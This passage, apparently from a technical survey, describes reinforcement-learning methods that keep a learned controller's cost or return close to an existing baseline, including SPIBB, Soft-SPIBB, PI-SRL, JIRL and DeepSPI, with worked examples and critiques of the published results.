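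These deductions assume the worst case, so the algorithm also calculates an allowance from the costs it has observed and uses the larger of the two. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the learner follows the baseline in round 1, so both have a cost of 10. The proportional allowance then leaves 5 unused. Adding the fixed allowance for round 2 gives 7, compared with 4 from the first calculation. (The published formula leaves out the fixed allowance from earlier rounds. Including it would give 9, which is still safe.) When the learner has departed from the baseline, the baseline's cost is unknown, so the algorithm uses the lowest value that fits the observations.

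If the designer sets the minimum cost too low or the other constants too high, the guarantee still holds but the learner has less freedom. Errors in the opposite direction remove the guarantee. If the true effect in the example were three times as large, the deviation in round 3 could add 12 to the cost when the algorithm had deducted only 4. Some costs have no finite $L_c$, such as the cost of a server that shuts down at a certain temperature.

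The baseline must also dampen disturbances, or at least not amplify them much. If differences doubled every round over a 24-round day, $\Gamma_1$ in the example would exceed 8 million, and the learner would have to stay within a millionth of a unit of the baseline. It would be safe but unable to improve on the baseline.

### What the constraint costs in reward

The guarantee does not depend on how good the learner is, so it holds from the first episode, even for a neural network with random weights. To maximize reward, Yang and colleagues train the learner with the correction as part of its environment. It can then learn to save its allowance for the hours when a departure is most valuable. To do this, it must observe the remaining allowance and the history of costs and deviations, so its input grows with the length of the run.

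Compared with the best unconstrained policy, and for models with a certain linear structure, the regret over $K$ episodes is at most about

$$K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} L_{Q,h}\left[\eta - \frac{\lambda\epsilon+\beta+\Delta_h}{\Gamma_h}\right]^+\right] + \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{H^3\bar V^2K}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the largest difference between the baseline's actions and those of the unconstrained optimum, $L_{Q,h}$ is the most that one unit of deviation can change the return, $\Delta_h$ is the extra allowance from observed costs, and $\bar V$ is the highest possible value. The superscript plus means that the bracket counts as zero when it is negative.

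The second term is the loss from learning, which becomes negligible per episode. The first is the loss from the constraint, which grows with every episode. In the example, if $\eta$ is 5 and $\Delta_h$ is zero, the bracket is $5 - 2/2 = 4$. A fixed allowance of 10 per round would reduce the bracket to zero. Yang and colleagues call the loss from the constraint inevitable. Some loss usually is, but the formula is only an upper limit, and the algorithm forbids some actions that the constraint would allow, so part of the loss may come from these extra restrictions.

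Tests of the algorithm used a simulated data centre, with records of renewable generation in California and computing demand from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The baseline's cost was 27.92 on average and 34.95 in the worst test run. A learner that ignored the cost averaged 2,070, with a worst run of 5,016. Another learner, trained to keep only its expected cost within the limit, met that limit on average but broke the anytime constraint in 27.5% of test runs with $\lambda = 2$ and 58.6% with $\lambda = 6$. The rate was probably higher with $\lambda = 6$ because the larger $\lambda$ also loosened the limit it was trained on. The algorithms that corrected each action never broke the constraint. Training with the correction in place always gave lower regret than adding it after training.

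These limits were loose. Each round has a cost of at least 1, and with $\lambda = 2$ and $\beta = 2$ the learner may incur a cost of 5 in a round where the baseline incurs 1. The tightest setting tested, $\lambda = 0$ with $\beta = 2$, still allows 3. The experiments confirm that the guarantee holds, but they are weaker evidence of how much a learner can gain when its cost must stay close to the baseline's.

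### Keeping a reserve when the dynamics are known

When the designer knows how actions change the state, the controller can calculate what the baseline would have done and needs fewer worst-case assumptions. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this to pumps that fill a rooftop water tank. A neural network proposes pumping when electricity is cheap and clean. The building also needs water for fires and supply failures, so the risk measure rises as the tank moves away from half full. It also rises with the pumps' power use. In every hour, the cumulative risk may be at most $1+\lambda$ times the baseline's.

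Two simple methods can't guarantee that the controller stays within the limit at every step. A fixed blend, such as 80% of the baseline's action and 20% of the network's, fails because a sufficiently bad proposal from the network can exceed the limit even at 20%. The second method permits any action that keeps total risk within the limit for the current hour, but this can leave no permitted action an hour later. Suppose the baseline's total risk is 200 and the controller's has reached the limit of 300. In the next hour, the baseline's tank would be exactly half full and add almost no risk, so the limit would barely rise. The real tank is 10 cubic metres below half full, which adds 100 if risk is the square of the difference, so the total would exceed the limit whatever the controller did.

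The solution is to hold back a reserve that grows with the difference between the two tanks:

$$R_h + q_h\,\lVert x_{h+1} - x_{h+1}^{b}\rVert^2 \le (1+\lambda)\,R_h^{b}.$$

Here $R_h$ and $R_h^b$ are the total risks of the controller and the baseline, and $x_{h+1}$ and $x_{h+1}^b$ are their next water levels. The factor $q_h$ is larger when more hours remain or $\lambda$ is smaller. With this reserve, the controller is always allowed to take the action that the baseline would take in its own simulated tank.

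In tests on 20 buildings over a year, the unrestricted network cut energy costs by 16% compared with the default baseline, and the restricted network with $\lambda = 0.4$ cut them by 6%. On Yang and colleagues' scale for worst-case risk, the baseline scored 2.04, the unrestricted network 6.17 and the restricted network 2.76. When they added heavy noise to the water demand, the baseline's score rose to 4.09 and the restricted network's to 4.36. The guarantee held, but the limit allowed about twice as much risk as before because the noise had made the baseline itself riskier.

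*Learning-Augmented Control* (2025) instead uses a controller that adjusts its confidence in predictions as it runs. The guarantee compares the controller's cost with that of the best decisions in hindsight, so it does not directly limit the loss relative to an existing controller.

### PI-SRL: the baseline acts in unfamiliar states

Many designers have a usable heuristic but none of these constants. They can still let the heuristic take over when the learner reaches a risky state, though without a guaranteed limit on the cost. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) does this with the PI-SRL algorithm, which treats unfamiliar states as risky.

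PI-SRL keeps a memory of states with an action for each. A new state is familiar if it lies within a distance $\theta$ of a stored one, where $\theta$ is the average distance that the system moves in one step under the baseline. The algorithm works in two stages:

1. It copies the baseline. In a familiar state it uses the stored action, and in an unfamiliar one the baseline acts and the algorithm stores what it did.
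2. It explores. In a familiar state it adds a small random change to the stored action, while the baseline still acts in unfamiliar states.

In the second stage, the algorithm learns only from episodes whose return is within 5% of the best so far, and it replaces a stored action only if the new one did better than expected. The typical size of the random changes, $\sigma$, controls the risk. García and Fernández start with a very small value and raise it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too great.

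In a car-parking simulation, the baseline drove the long way round an obstacle. With PI-SRL's risk parameter $\sigma$ set to $0.0009$, the car never crashed but improved only slightly. With $\sigma = 0.09$, it found a shorter route and collected about 29% more reward over 500 attempts than the baseline would have, but collided 79 times on average. The trade-off between reward and safety was better in a helicopter simulation, where a return closer to zero means steadier hovering. The baseline averaged about $-78{,}000$ per episode. PI-SRL averaged $-36{,}000$ over 5,000 episodes without a crash at a medium risk setting, and $-15{,}000$ with some crashes at a higher setting.

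The method relies on a baseline that can demonstrate the task safely and can usually return the system from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one, but the baseline need not be a good policy otherwise. García and Fernández also tested PI-SRL with a poor policy in its initial memory. If the helicopter crashed occasionally under the initial policy, PI-SRL still learned to hover almost optimally, but with more crashes during learning. If it crashed in nearly every episode, PI-SRL improved on the initial policy but stopped improving well short of a good one.

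Familiar states can also become dangerous when conditions change. After PI-SRL had learned to park, García and Fernández tripled the random error in the steering. The car then hit the wall repeatedly, even with $\sigma = 0$, when the algorithm added no exploration of its own. Distance from stored states also doesn't always measure danger well, since a car just before a wall may be very close to a stored state in which it still had room to turn. The baseline takes over only once the state is unfamiliar, and by then a collision may be unavoidable.

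### JIRL: control shifts as the learner agrees

Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues (2022), in *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret*, base the decision on how closely the learner agrees with the baseline. Their method, JIRL, aims to reduce *baseline regret*, which they define as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \max(r_t^b - r_t,\ 0)\right],$$

where $r_t^b$ is the baseline's reward and $r_t$ the reward during training. Steps on which the learner does better count as zero, so it can't build up a performance budget to pay for later losses.

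At each step, JIRL obtains an action from the baseline and lets the learner act only if

$$\prod_i \pi(a_i^b \mid s_i) > C\prod_i \rho_i.$$

The left side is high when the learner's policy gives high probability to the baseline's recent actions $a_i^b$. On the right, $\rho_i$ adds the randomness of the learner's policy to the distance between its average action and the baseline's, and the designer sets the constant $C$. Including several recent steps helps catch a car that drifts off the road through many small steering errors. As training makes the learner more certain, the test lets it depart further from the baseline.

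When the baseline acts, JIRL also trains the learner on an invented result for the action the learner would have taken. This result has the same next state but a lower reward, and the reduction grows with the distance between the two actions. This teaches the learner to imitate the baseline first. It can also bias the learner's estimates of its own actions, so the invented results have to drop out of the training data later.

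Dey and colleagues compared JIRL with two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO, which change the policy in limited steps and here started from an imitation of the baseline. The table shows total baseline regret, averaged over five runs, with the better of the two algorithms for each task:

| Task | JIRL | TRPO or PPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 3,467 | 37,290 | 11 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 2,863 | 60,744 | 21 |
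| Walking on two legs | 16,814 | 33,039 | 2 |

In the walking task, almost 99% of JIRL's regret came after the learner had taken full control. The baseline had prevented most of the early losses, but it stopped intervening before the learner was ready. JIRL worked better on a real model car, cutting its average lap time from 13.5 to 9.4 seconds in 45 minutes of training, with very little baseline regret.

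Dey and colleagues state that JIRL gives no limit on baseline regret, and that no method could without assumptions about the task. They do assume a baseline that can supply an action at every step, or a human driver who intervenes when necessary. The baseline doesn't have to be optimal, but the switching test doesn't use the reward, so a learner that confidently imitates a bad baseline passes it. The k-Shield's handover does depend on reward, but it compares the reward only with earlier rewards.

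### Several heuristics as a check on a finished controller

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, use heuristics to find where an already trained controller fails. One of their examples is Sage, a learned controller that decides how fast to send data over a network. On a fast link that occasionally lost packets, Sage slowed down too much and achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, a hand-written controller.

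Their system, REGUARD, searches for such cases by varying the network conditions to maximise

$$\max_{b} J(b;e) - J(\pi;e),$$

where $e$ is a sequence of network conditions, $\pi$ the learned controller and $b$ any of several heuristics. Comparing with the best heuristic under each set of conditions rules out cases in which the network is so bad that every controller fails. In the cases it found, Sage performed 64% worse than the reference, compared with 1.7% under normal conditions.

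REGUARD then compares the two controllers' decisions and derives simple rules, for example that Sage should send faster when certain measurements are unusually high. While the network runs, if a rule matches, it shifts Sage's action by a fixed step. Otherwise, Sage's action is unchanged. For three learned controllers, the first set of rules reduced the worst gaps by 79% to 85%. Additional training on the difficult cases had recovered only part of Sage's throughput in those cases and had made Sage perform worse under normal conditions.

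These rules do not limit the loss at each step. Hè and colleagues prove that the controller's worst avoidable loss is at least as large as the gap found by the search. Guaranteeing an upper limit on the loss requires a constraint like the anytime-competitive one. If none of the heuristics does well under some conditions, the measured gap is small, and REGUARD is likely to miss a failure that a better controller could have avoided.

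## Learning from the records of an existing controller

The learners described so far could try actions on the real system or in a simulator, but some tasks allow neither. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) mentions crop management, where the effect of a decision may take years to appear, and controllers that run on many devices and are hard to replace quickly. A bad update to such a system can do damage for a long time.

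The operator has a log of states, actions and rewards from the controller already in use, which serves as the baseline. *Safe policy improvement* means trying to compute a better policy from that log, while guaranteeing with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the new policy's expected return is no more than $\zeta$ below the baseline's. For example, if the baseline's expected return is 0.4, $\zeta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, then at least 95% of the logs that the baseline might have produced must lead to a policy with an expected return of 0.3 or more.

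The simplest method estimates a model from the log and computes the best policy in that model. If an action led to a certain state in 30 of 40 recorded cases, the model gives that transition a probability of 75%. This works well for actions that the baseline took often. But if the baseline took an action only once and happened to get a good result, the model gives that result a probability of 100%, and the new policy may choose that action every time.

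### Worst-case return and worst-case gain

A more careful method considers every model that fits the log reasonably well. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh let the transition probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by up to an error $e(s,a)$, which shrinks as the log contains more examples of action $a$ in state $s$. The designer can then pursue either of two goals:

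$$\max_\pi \min_M J(\pi, M) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\pi \min_M \big[J(\pi, M) - J(b, M)\big].$$

Here $M$ ranges over the plausible models and $b$ is the baseline. The left expression maximises the worst-case return, and the right one maximises the worst-case gain over the baseline. Petrik and colleagues call the second approach minimising the robust baseline regret.

Suppose a shop sells heaters, and its records don't show whether demand is generally weak or strong. It could stay with its current supplier, switch to a cheaper one or close:

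| Policy | Return if demand is weak | Return if demand is strong | Worst return | Worst gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current supplier (baseline) | −10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Cheaper supplier | −9 | 11 | −9 | 1 |
| Close the shop | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The returns for the two suppliers come from an example by Petrik and colleagues. Maximising the worst return leads to closing the shop, a costly mistake if demand is strong. Maximising the worst gain leads to choosing the cheaper supplier.

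Designers who maximise the worst return usually add a safety check that requires the new policy's worst return to exceed the baseline's best. Closing the shop fails because it returns 0 and the baseline's best return is 10, so the shop keeps its current supplier. The cheaper supplier returns 1 more than the current one whatever the demand, but its worst return is −9, so it would also fail the check, as would the baseline itself.

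Sometimes only a randomised policy can guarantee a gain. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 under one model and nothing under the other, and a second action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing each half the time guarantees an expected gain of 0.5 under either model.

The worst-case gain is much harder to compute than the worst-case return. An algorithm can find a policy's worst return by picking, in each state, the transition probabilities that lead to the lowest value. This doesn't work for the gain, because the same transition probabilities also affect the baseline. A change that hurts the new policy might hurt the baseline more, so the worst choice in one state depends on the choices in others. Petrik and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, even for checking a single given policy. Their proof translates logical puzzles into the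 problem, with the choice of model deciding which variables are true. A fast general method would therefore also solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known method can do.

The problem becomes tractable if the log shows exactly what happens after the baseline's actions. The baseline then has the same return in every plausible model, so maximising the worst-case return also maximises the worst-case gain over the baseline. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm assumes this. They tested it on a simulated battery that buys and sells electricity, with a baseline that distinguished only 3 price levels instead of 10. The battery's physics was known, so they only had to estimate the price changes. Their algorithm improved on the baseline more than the alternatives did in most cases, but the results are averages over five runs and so provide little evidence about rare failures.

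Laroche and colleagues object that the assumption is very restrictive. If the baseline sometimes takes each action in each state, assuming perfect knowledge of its actions means assuming perfect knowledge of the whole system. The algorithm then relies entirely on the estimated model, as the simplest method does.

### SPIBB: one update by hand

Laroche and colleagues avoid the hard optimisation problem with an algorithm called SPIBB, short for "safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping". It limits what the new policy may change:

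1. Count how often each action appears in the log in each state, and estimate a model from the same data.
2. Mark every action that appears fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in a state.
3. Give each marked action the same probability as under the baseline.
4. Give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the values for the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

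Take a network controller that can raise, keep or lower a connection threshold. In one state the log contains 180 decisions, and $N_\wedge$ is 20:

| Action | Baseline probability | Times in the log | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 0.1 | 16 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Keep | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lower | 0.4 | 64 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Raising the threshold looks best, but only on the evidence of 16 cases, so its probability stays at 0.1. The other 0.9 goes to lowering, the better of the two well-tested actions. The estimated value of the state rises from

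$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.62$$

to $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.72$.

Suppose the 16 cases turned out well by chance, and the true value of raising the threshold is 0.2. The baseline's value is then 0.55 and the new policy's is 0.65. The gain is still 0.10 because both policies raise the threshold equally often, so the error cancels out, as the uncertain demand did for the two suppliers. A learner that chose the action with the highest estimated value would always raise the threshold, and would get 0.2 instead of the estimated 0.9.

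SPIBB can only improve a baseline that varies its actions in a given state. If a hand-written rule always takes the same action there, the log has no examples of the others. SPIBB then leaves the probabilities of those other actions at zero, so the new policy is a copy of the old one. Many heuristics are deterministic, and their owners would have to add some random variation before collecting data.

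Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may lower the probability of a marked action but not raise it. If the estimated value of raising the threshold were 0.3, SPIBB would still raise it 10% of the time, while the variant would stop doing so. The variant has no safety guarantee, because it may drop a good action after a few unlucky results. In most of their experiments, however, it was safer and performed better than the original, probably because the actions a sensible controller rarely takes tend to be bad. When they collected the data with a random policy instead, the original did slightly better.

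### The sample bound: 8.2 million observations

How often must an action appear in the log before its estimate is reliable? Laroche and colleagues start from a bound for the simplest method. If every action appears at least $N$ times in every state, the best policy in the estimated model meets the target, where

$$N = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

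Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return in absolute terms. Take 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, returns scaled so that $V_{\max} = 1$, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The fraction in front is

$$\frac{8}{0.01 \times 0.0025} = 320{,}000,$$

and the logarithm is about 25.6. The log must therefore contain about 8.2 million examples of each action in each state, or 820 million in total.

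SPIBB doesn't need this many examples of every action, because it copies the baseline where data are scarce. But its own guarantee still depends on the threshold:

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} - \hat g,$$

where $\hat g$ is the gain over the baseline in the estimated model. With no estimated gain, a $\zeta$ of 0.1 requires a threshold of about 33 million. If the estimated gain is 0.1, the requirement drops to 8.2 million.

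Laroche and colleagues used thresholds from 5 to 100 in their experiments on a task of this size. With a threshold of 100 and no estimated gain, the formula gives a $\zeta$ of about 57. Returns lie between −1 and 1, so no policy could fall short of the baseline by more than 2, and a bound of 57 rules out nothing. A higher threshold would not have helped, because even their largest logs contained only 10,000 runs of roughly 20 steps each. That is about 200,000 decisions in total, far fewer than the bound requires for one action in one state.

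The bound is so large partly because it has to cover every possible distribution of next states, which is where $2^{|S|}$ comes from. It also allows for small errors at each step adding up over the whole run. Later work has looked for ways to reduce the requirement. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* describes how to compute the necessary threshold by binary search for a given $\zeta$ and $\delta$. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which combines safe policy improvement with a shield, still calls the amount of data needed for each action substantial. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds therefore comes from experiments.

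### Average results and the worst 1% of runs

The main experiment uses a five-by-five grid with a goal in the opposite corner. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, backwards 5% and to each side 10%. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, which is worth less the longer it takes. The baseline scores 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6.

In each of 100,000 runs, Laroche and colleagues generated a new log, trained a policy on it with each method, and measured each policy's true performance. They reported the mean over all runs and the mean over the worst 1%. The second mean shows how well each method performs for an operator with an unlucky log.

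| Method | Mean over all runs | Mean over the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy in the estimated model | above the baseline, but far from optimal | far below the baseline, at times even with very large logs |
| Best worst-case return, without the safety check | worse than the method above | too low to appear on the chart |
| Penalty for rarely tried actions | among the best, if well tuned | below the baseline with small logs |
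| SPIBB | close to the best | at or above the baseline, with slight exceptions for the smallest logs |
| SPIBB variant | among the best | above the baseline |

The policies with the best worst-case return stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, instead of moving toward the goal. Their return was reliably zero. With the safety check, this method always fell back on the baseline.

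The simplest method sometimes performed worse as the log grew, probably because of how it valued rare actions. It gave any action missing from the log the lowest possible value, so the new policy avoided it. In a larger log, the same action might appear once or twice, and a lucky result could make it look excellent. The problem disappeared when a random policy collected the data, which spread the examples more evenly.

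The penalty method subtracts from the reward an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. It worked well with a penalty setting of 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved much like the simplest method, and at 0.004 the policy was too cautious to approach the goal. An operator who has only a log can't choose among these settings by testing them on the real system.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a method that checks candidate policies on data held back from training. The candidates mix the learned policy with the baseline in steps of 10%. The method reweights the held-back runs by importance sampling to calculate a lower bound on each candidate's performance, then returns the candidate with the highest bound. This came close to being safe in the grid experiment, although the best setting corresponded to a confidence of only 10%. The method becomes impractical for long runs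 because few recorded runs match the candidate. If a candidate always takes an action that the baseline takes half the time, only about one in a thousand recorded runs of 10 steps matches it throughout, and about one in a million runs of 20 steps.

The best method depends on how strong the baseline is. In an experiment on randomly generated tasks with 50 states, Laroche and colleagues varied the baseline's performance between a random policy's and the optimal policy's. With a baseline 10% of the way to the optimum, the simplest method was safe and had better results than SPIBB, which was too cautious when the logs were small. With a baseline 90% of the way there, only SPIBB and its variant were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Copying the baseline is therefore most useful when the existing controller is already good and a learner can easily make things worse.

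### Soft-SPIBB and the correction of its theory

SPIBB treats an action with 19 examples as unknown and one with 20 as known. In Soft-SPIBB, introduced by Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, any probability may change, but changes to uncertain actions use up more of a fixed allowance:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s) - b(a\mid s)\big| \le \epsilon \quad \text{in every state } s.$$

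For a task with 25 states, 3 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, one of their error formulas is almost exactly $4/\sqrt{N}$, which gives errors of 1 for raising, 0.4 for keeping and 0.5 for lowering in the threshold example. If the allowance $\epsilon$ is 0.28, the learner can move a probability of at most 0.2 from keeping to raising, because $0.2 \times (0.4 + 1) = 0.28$. It could instead move about 0.31 from keeping to lowering.

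On the estimated values, the first change gains 0.08 and the second gains 0.06, so the learner raises the threshold more often. If raising it is really worth only 0.2, doing so lowers the value of the state from 0.55 to 0.49. SPIBB would have excluded this kind of risk, but Soft-SPIBB accepts it in return for more freedom to improve. In Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments with strong baselines, Soft-SPIBB outperformed SPIBB on average and in the worst runs.

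They also stated that the method was provably safe, but Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, found a fault in the argument. Nadjahi and colleagues had proved two results. One requires that in every state, the new policy be at least as good as the baseline when both are scored with the estimated values of the baseline's actions. The full algorithm doesn't enforce this, since after the first update it uses the values of its own latest policy. The other result assumes that the estimates don't become much less reliable from one step to the next:

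$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big] \le \kappa\, e(s_t, a_t), \qquad \kappa < \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

Scholl and colleagues' counterexample has a single starting state with one action, which leads to one of $n$ end states with equal probability. Errors are proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits. If the log contains 100 runs and each of four end states is visited 25 times, the error in each end state is twice the error at the start. In general, it is at least $\sqrt{n}$ times as large on average. At a discount factor of 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.05, so two end states are enough to violate it.

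The problem also arises outside artificial cases. Scholl and colleagues looked for a baseline and a log that satisfied the assumption throughout one of the random tasks from the earlier experiments, but found none at discount factors above 0.6.

The corrected algorithm adds the missing requirement as a constraint. It also estimates the baseline's action values by averaging the logged returns that followed each action, because the error formula is valid for such averages. With these changes, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The corrected version performed almost as well as the original.

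This guarantee is as weak in practice as SPIBB's. The best settings for the random tasks were $\epsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 1$. At a discount factor of 0.95, the permitted shortfall is 40 times the largest possible return, and a $\delta$ of 1 means the guarantee holds with a probability of at least zero. The correction shows what a valid proof needs, but it gives no further evidence of safety at these settings.

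Scholl and colleagues also tried a more realistic baseline. In their test, a boat on a river earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. The baseline steers towards the middle of the river and then paddles back, with 10% random actions to add variety to the log. Over 10,000 runs, methods that limit changes to the baseline did best in the worst 1%, while a penalty for uncertain actions gave the highest mean. The pattern was less clear on the random tasks, where a different penalty method had the best worst-case results once the log contained more than 100 runs. They tuned every method on the same tasks used to evaluate it, so these results are probably better than an operator with a single log could expect.

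### When the baseline is unknown

All these methods require the probability that the baseline would take each action. In medicine or customer service, the log often records what people did but not the rule they followed. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates the baseline from the log. If staff chose an action in 30 of 100 visits to a state, its estimated probability is 30%. If several people with different habits produced the log, the estimate describes a mixture of their habits.

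The guarantee remains, but the permitted shortfall increases by

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\,|S|\,|A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $n$ is the number of recorded runs, and the accepted probability of failure rises by $2\delta'$. For the five-by-five grid with $\delta' = 0.025$, keeping this increase to 0.1 takes about 25 million runs. Longer runs don't help, because the steps within a run depend on one another.

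The method worked with much less data in a simulated helicopter task. The helicopter starts in one corner of a field, and the reward is up to 10 for leaving the field near the opposite corner. Flying too fast ends the run with a reward of -1. The helicopter's position and speed vary continuously, so exactly the same state never occurs twice. The learner uses neural networks and replaces the counts with *pseudo-counts*, in which a recorded state counts for more the closer it is to the current one. The theory for finite tasks doesn't cover this version.

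The baseline averaged 2.27. Simão and colleagues trained each method on 1,000 logs of each size, with these results:

| Method | Average, 3,000 steps | Share of policies above the baseline | Average, 10,000 steps | Share of policies above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, known baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB, known baseline | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100.0% |
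| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Ordinary deep Q-network | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

A neural network produced the estimated baselines in this table by imitating the recorded actions. With the smaller log, the network alone scored only 1.47. SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB recovered the lost performance and slightly more, but about a quarter of the Soft-SPIBB policies and over 40% of the SPIBB policies still scored below the true baseline. An operator who wanted 95% confidence of an improvement would need the larger log or a written copy of the baseline.

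### Antenna tilt from recorded decisions

*Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) applied the neural-network version of SPIBB to antenna tilt. The simulated cellular network was the same size as the one Feghhi and colleagues used for their shield, but the learner trained only on recorded decisions. It also used a discount factor of 0.9, so it took later consequences into account.

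They tested two baselines separately, a rule-based controller and a deep Q-network whose training they stopped early. The table shows the average reward over 20 runs, the average over the worst 5% of runs, and the reward of the worst cell. Zero would be a perfect score.

| Policy | Average | Worst 5% of runs | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.562 | −0.649 | −0.681 |
| Early-stopped network | −0.327 | −0.448 | −0.527 |
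| SPIBB trained on its records | −0.278 | −0.399 | −0.486 |
| Rule-based controller | −0.219 | −0.309 | −0.626 |
| SPIBB trained on its records | −0.151 | −0.224 | −0.295 |
| Best policy found | −0.141 | −0.211 | −0.295 |

(The published table gives the worst-cell result for the second SPIBB policy as 0.295, apparently without its minus sign.)

Starting from the rule-based controller, SPIBB closed 87.2% of the gap to the best policy. The improvement is large compared with the variation between runs. The figures for the worst 5% are less certain because each comes from a single run out of 20. The rule-based controller was better on average than the early-stopped network, but it served the worst cell less well.

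These results come from logs of only 100 decisions, and the method published differs from the one with the safety proof. The published method's pseudo-count adds up the distances to recorded states, so as printed, a state far from all the data would count as more familiar than one close to it. The final controller also picks actions at random, with higher probabilities for higher estimated values, and doesn't have to keep the baseline's probabilities for rarely recorded actions. The baseline affects the value estimates during learning, but that alone doesn't limit what the final controller does.

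The paper also gives the threshold $N_\wedge$ inconsistently, as 100 for the table but as 10 for the 87.2% improvement, which follows from the table's figures. With 100 records and ordinary counts, a threshold of 100 would make SPIBB copy the baseline almost everywhere, so 10 seems more likely. Vannella and colleagues found that the results depended strongly on the threshold, especially with the rule-based controller. They suggest that its nearly deterministic decisions leave too little variety in the log. The early-stopped network varied its actions more, and the policies trained on its records outperformed the network at every threshold they tried.

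### DeepSPI: a reference that changes with the learner

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) applies safe policy improvement to a learner that continues to act and collect data. Its algorithm, DeepSPI, also learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts rewards and next states from a compressed description of the current state.

The reference in DeepSPI is the learner's own current policy, which changes after every update. The new policy $\pi'$ has to stay close to the current policy $\pi$:

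$$2 - C \ \le\ \frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} \ \le\ C, \qquad 1 < C < 2.$$

With $C = 1.2$, an action that the current policy takes 10% of the time can have a probability between 8% and 12% after the next update. Each later update applies the limit to the new probability, so after ten updates the policy could take the action more than 60% of the time. SPIBB would keep a rarely recorded action at the baseline's 10% after any number of updates, because its baseline and log stay fixed.

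Small updates reduce the danger of relying on the model where it has little data. In one of Delgrange and colleagues' examples, the world model predicts a reward of 20 in a region that the current policy almost never enters, although the true rewards there are negative. A learner that planned freely in the model would go straight to that region. A learner with limited updates visits it slightly more often, collects data and can correct the model before the next update. A learner with a fixed log can't collect more data, so SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for the rare action.

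For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Delgrange and colleagues prove that the policy never gets worse from one update to the next and eventually becomes optimal. This result assumes that the learner knows the exact advantage of each action over the current policy, and that the first policy takes every action with nonzero probability. Under these conditions, a learner that starts from an existing controller would never perform worse than that controller. With a learned world model, the guarantee allows for an error that depends on the model's quality, and these errors can add up over updates. If each update could lose 0.01, a hundred updates could leave the learner 1 below the original controller. A guarantee measured against a fixed baseline, rather than the previous policy, limits the total loss.

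In tests on 57 Atari video games, DeepSPI matched or outperformed PPO. The results show that the method can learn well in complex tasks, but the experiment did not test whether DeepSPI always performs at least as well as an existing controller.

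## Several imperfect controllers: beating the best one in each state

SPIBB and its successors improve on a single existing controller, but many systems have several, each with its own strengths. For example, engineers have written many rules for sharing jobs among computers, and a self-driving car could learn from both simple feedback controllers and human drivers. When these baselines choose different actions, the learner needs a way to decide between them. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) proposes the standard that the learner should do at least as well from every state as whichever baseline is best from that state. The paper calls the baselines "oracles", although the ones in its experiments are mediocre or worse.

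### Mixing, picking and switching

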